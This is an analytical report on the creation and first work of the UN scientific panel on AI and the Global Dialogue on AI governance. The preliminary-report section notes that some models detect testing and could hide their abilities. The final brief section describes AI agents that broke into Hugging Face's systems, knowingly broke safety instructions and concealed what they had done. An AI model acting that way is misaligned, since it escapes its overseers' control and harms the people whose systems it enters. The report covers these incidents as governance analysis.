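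Their paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by an Oxford University AI governance programme and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Council and the Carnegie Corporation. They argued that AI is harder to assess than the climate because companies keep much of the newest data to themselves and researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. They concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two.

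Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN run a slow, broad process in which governments helped write reports on the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Meanwhile, independent scientists would publish a yearly assessment of the risks from the most advanced systems. This assessment would continue the report that the British government had commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, and would have a permanent home at a body such as the OECD. Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientist-led process inside the UN because they feared it would dilute the discussion of risk and still not win the political acceptance that governments' involvement brings. The UN ended up with something quite close to that scientist-led process.

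In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to fit both aims into one body. They finished this version on 28 April 2025, while governments were still negotiating. The draft under negotiation had 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and a separate committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly but serving as individuals. The Oxford proposal would have replaced that committee with a council of 40 member states and barred anyone with current ties to industry or government from the expert committee.

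If a government on this council disliked a sentence about job losses, for example, it could add a footnote of dissent on its own, but changing the sentence would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. The finished report would need the same majority, so blocking it would take 14 governments, rather than the one that could block it under a consensus rule.

### Four ways to assess risk

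Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led research for the advisory body, was more interested in where the evidence would come from. Her article *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* appeared in IPI's journal, the Global Observatory, in September 2025, after governments had agreed on the panel's terms but before it had any members. She described four methods that the UN and related bodies already use for other risks.

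| Method | Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Scale | One of her examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Global | IPCC | Can miss national conditions |
| UN assessments of countries | UN | UN | National | Famine monitoring | Expensive, and hard to coordinate with many national agencies |
| National self-reports | National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | National and global | World Health Organization's monitoring of epidemic risk | Uneven quality, with late or incomplete reports |
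| Shared data | UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank's climate data portal | None given |

One weakness of shared data, which she doesn't mention, is that a government needs analysts to use it, and many of the countries most worried about being left behind in AI have few.

Famine monitors assess a country on a five-level scale, and the UN can intervene once the country passes a set level. Nobody has a comparable scale for AI. Fournier-Tombs pointed out that an MIT database already listed 1,600 AI risks. She wanted the panel to choose a method it could repeat every year, because without one, governments could not tell whether their policies were working.

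She expected the panel to start with a global assessment, especially if it wanted a report ready for a dialogue in 2026, and to add national assessments later. An existing observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, could do the national measuring.

Criminals can use AI against people in a country that has hardly adopted it, so her premise that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk is doubtful. The panel later found that poorer countries were disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they had fewer means of coping with it.

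### What the Assembly agreed

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which ran from January to July 2025 and produced a first draft and four revisions, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Outside organisations had three weeks in February to send written comments. The Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted robust help building capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

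The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Company employees and government officials can join if they disclose any conflicts of interest, so the rule is looser than the one Oxford proposed.

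Each year the panel must publish one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add thematic briefs. It reviews existing research and does no experiments. Governments can comment when the co-chairs appear before the Assembly, which happens up to twice a year, but they have no power over the text. The panel, the dialogue and the Compact all exclude military AI.

The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair each meeting and write a summary at the end. Governments gave neither the dialogue nor the panel its own budget. The UN has to support both from existing resources and voluntary donations, and it must make the donations public. The donors for the panel's first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

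### Forty members and a recorded vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed everyone on Guterres's list on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 member states did not vote.

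The United States demanded a vote on appointing the panel, though it had let the resolution pass without one six months earlier. It called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Its representative said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The charge that the UN was trying to "regulate or stifle" AI was exaggerated, since neither body can regulate anyone. But the opposition of the country with most of the world's AI computing power is still a serious problem for the panel.

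Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not specify which ones should disqualify someone. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against only him. The United Kingdom supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

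The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa, the region with the smallest share of states in the advisory body's count of AI initiatives. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers therefore face what the members call an "evidence dilemma". If they act now, they may act on weak evidence, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late.

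Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them, and could hide their abilities. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight.

The panel also found that AI development is extremely concentrated. Seventy-five percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and 15 percent is in China. Poorer countries can get access to AI and still have no say in how it works. In one test of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides".

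The members said they could not reach a confident conclusion on several important questions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to jobs, and how much more likely it makes a deliberately created pandemic. For example, employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect.

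Of Fournier-Tombs's four methods, the report comes closest to a global assessment, the one she had predicted. It includes some national figures, such as the American and Danish ones, but its main findings do not score countries by risk or set a scale that the panel could use again next year. In her version the UN collects the data, whereas the panel took its data from others, including the companies it was assessing. For example, its only source for the statement that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code was a blog post by Google's chief executive.

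The panel also repeated a UN trade and development report's claim that 118 countries take no part in major discussions on AI governance. That figure almost certainly comes from the advisory body, which left out everything done through the UN. It poorly described participation in July 2026, when the panel was about to present its report to delegations from 163 countries.

Its members mostly kept to their instruction not to prescribe policy, but they did write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. They also called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Readers who share the American view of the UN's role may see that suggestion as the UN recommending itself, although the members write as individuals.

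The main argument for this design is speed, since line-by-line approval would have made a report in three months impossible. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the experts for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly, which suggests that the report had some appeal in China as well as among Western governments. According to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, not only those of the few countries that develop AI.

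The panel's disclaimer also says that members broadly agreed but did not have to endorse every point. It does not say who disagreed or about what. The footnotes in the Oxford proposal would have recorded disagreements among governments, and the panel could record those among its own members in the same way without giving governments any power over the text.

The UN panel's report and Bengio's assessment of advanced AI, which has continued outside the UN, roughly match the two reports that Pouget and colleagues wanted, though governments do not help write either. The panel cites the assessment's 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma. This saves effort, but it means the two reports are not fully independent checks on each other.

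### Two days in Geneva

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. But the UN counted delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 member states did not send one.

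Even so, this was a real improvement in participation. Only 75 states had joined any of the advisory body's seven initiatives, so more than 80 of the 163 delegations must have come from countries that had joined none. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, made a similar case before the meeting in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It saw the choice of two small countries to co-chair the dialogue as an attempt to move the discussion away from the Western governments that usually dominate it.

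What the delegations achieved is less clear. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", as the ITU reported, an allusion to the conference that founded the UN in 1945. The meeting produced a summary instead. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
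- Closing the divides in computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Hardly any government would object to these statements, and most were already in the Compact. None mentions testing advanced models or the panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind, although safe AI systems are the first topic the resolution lists for the dialogue. Some delegations may well have raised these subjects, but the co-chairs did not include them among the areas of convergence.

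The format may be part of the problem. If each of 163 delegations speaks for three minutes, the speeches alone take more than eight hours. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a roadmap to identify the dialogue's priorities and set out a predictable process for acting on them. That seems a sensible answer to the short meetings, though governments would still have to want to follow it.

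### The brief on loss of control

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a goal the system's developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow the system to do so. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

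According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

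In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. They wanted more attention to corporate liability, and asked why the panel had chosen this incident, and AI agents, for its first brief. They also criticised the panel as opaque.

Their first complaint is only partly fair. The panel did point to neglected security, and discussed incident reporting and independent scrutiny of the kind used in aviation and medicine. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can be at fault for running a badly secured test of an agent that then pursues goals nobody gave it. But the panel's emphasis matters because diplomats read its work, and a government may fund research if it sees mainly a training problem, or change its liability law if it sees mainly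 negligence. The complaint about opacity is stronger, because a panel that answers to no government for its text should at least explain how it chooses its subjects.

### Preparing for New York

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel plans to have its next annual report ready for the meeting.

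The new co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors, who only had to summarise what they heard. Under the resolution, they must lead talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for governing AI internationally. Those understandings will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue on their present terms, although the panel's members are appointed until February 2029.
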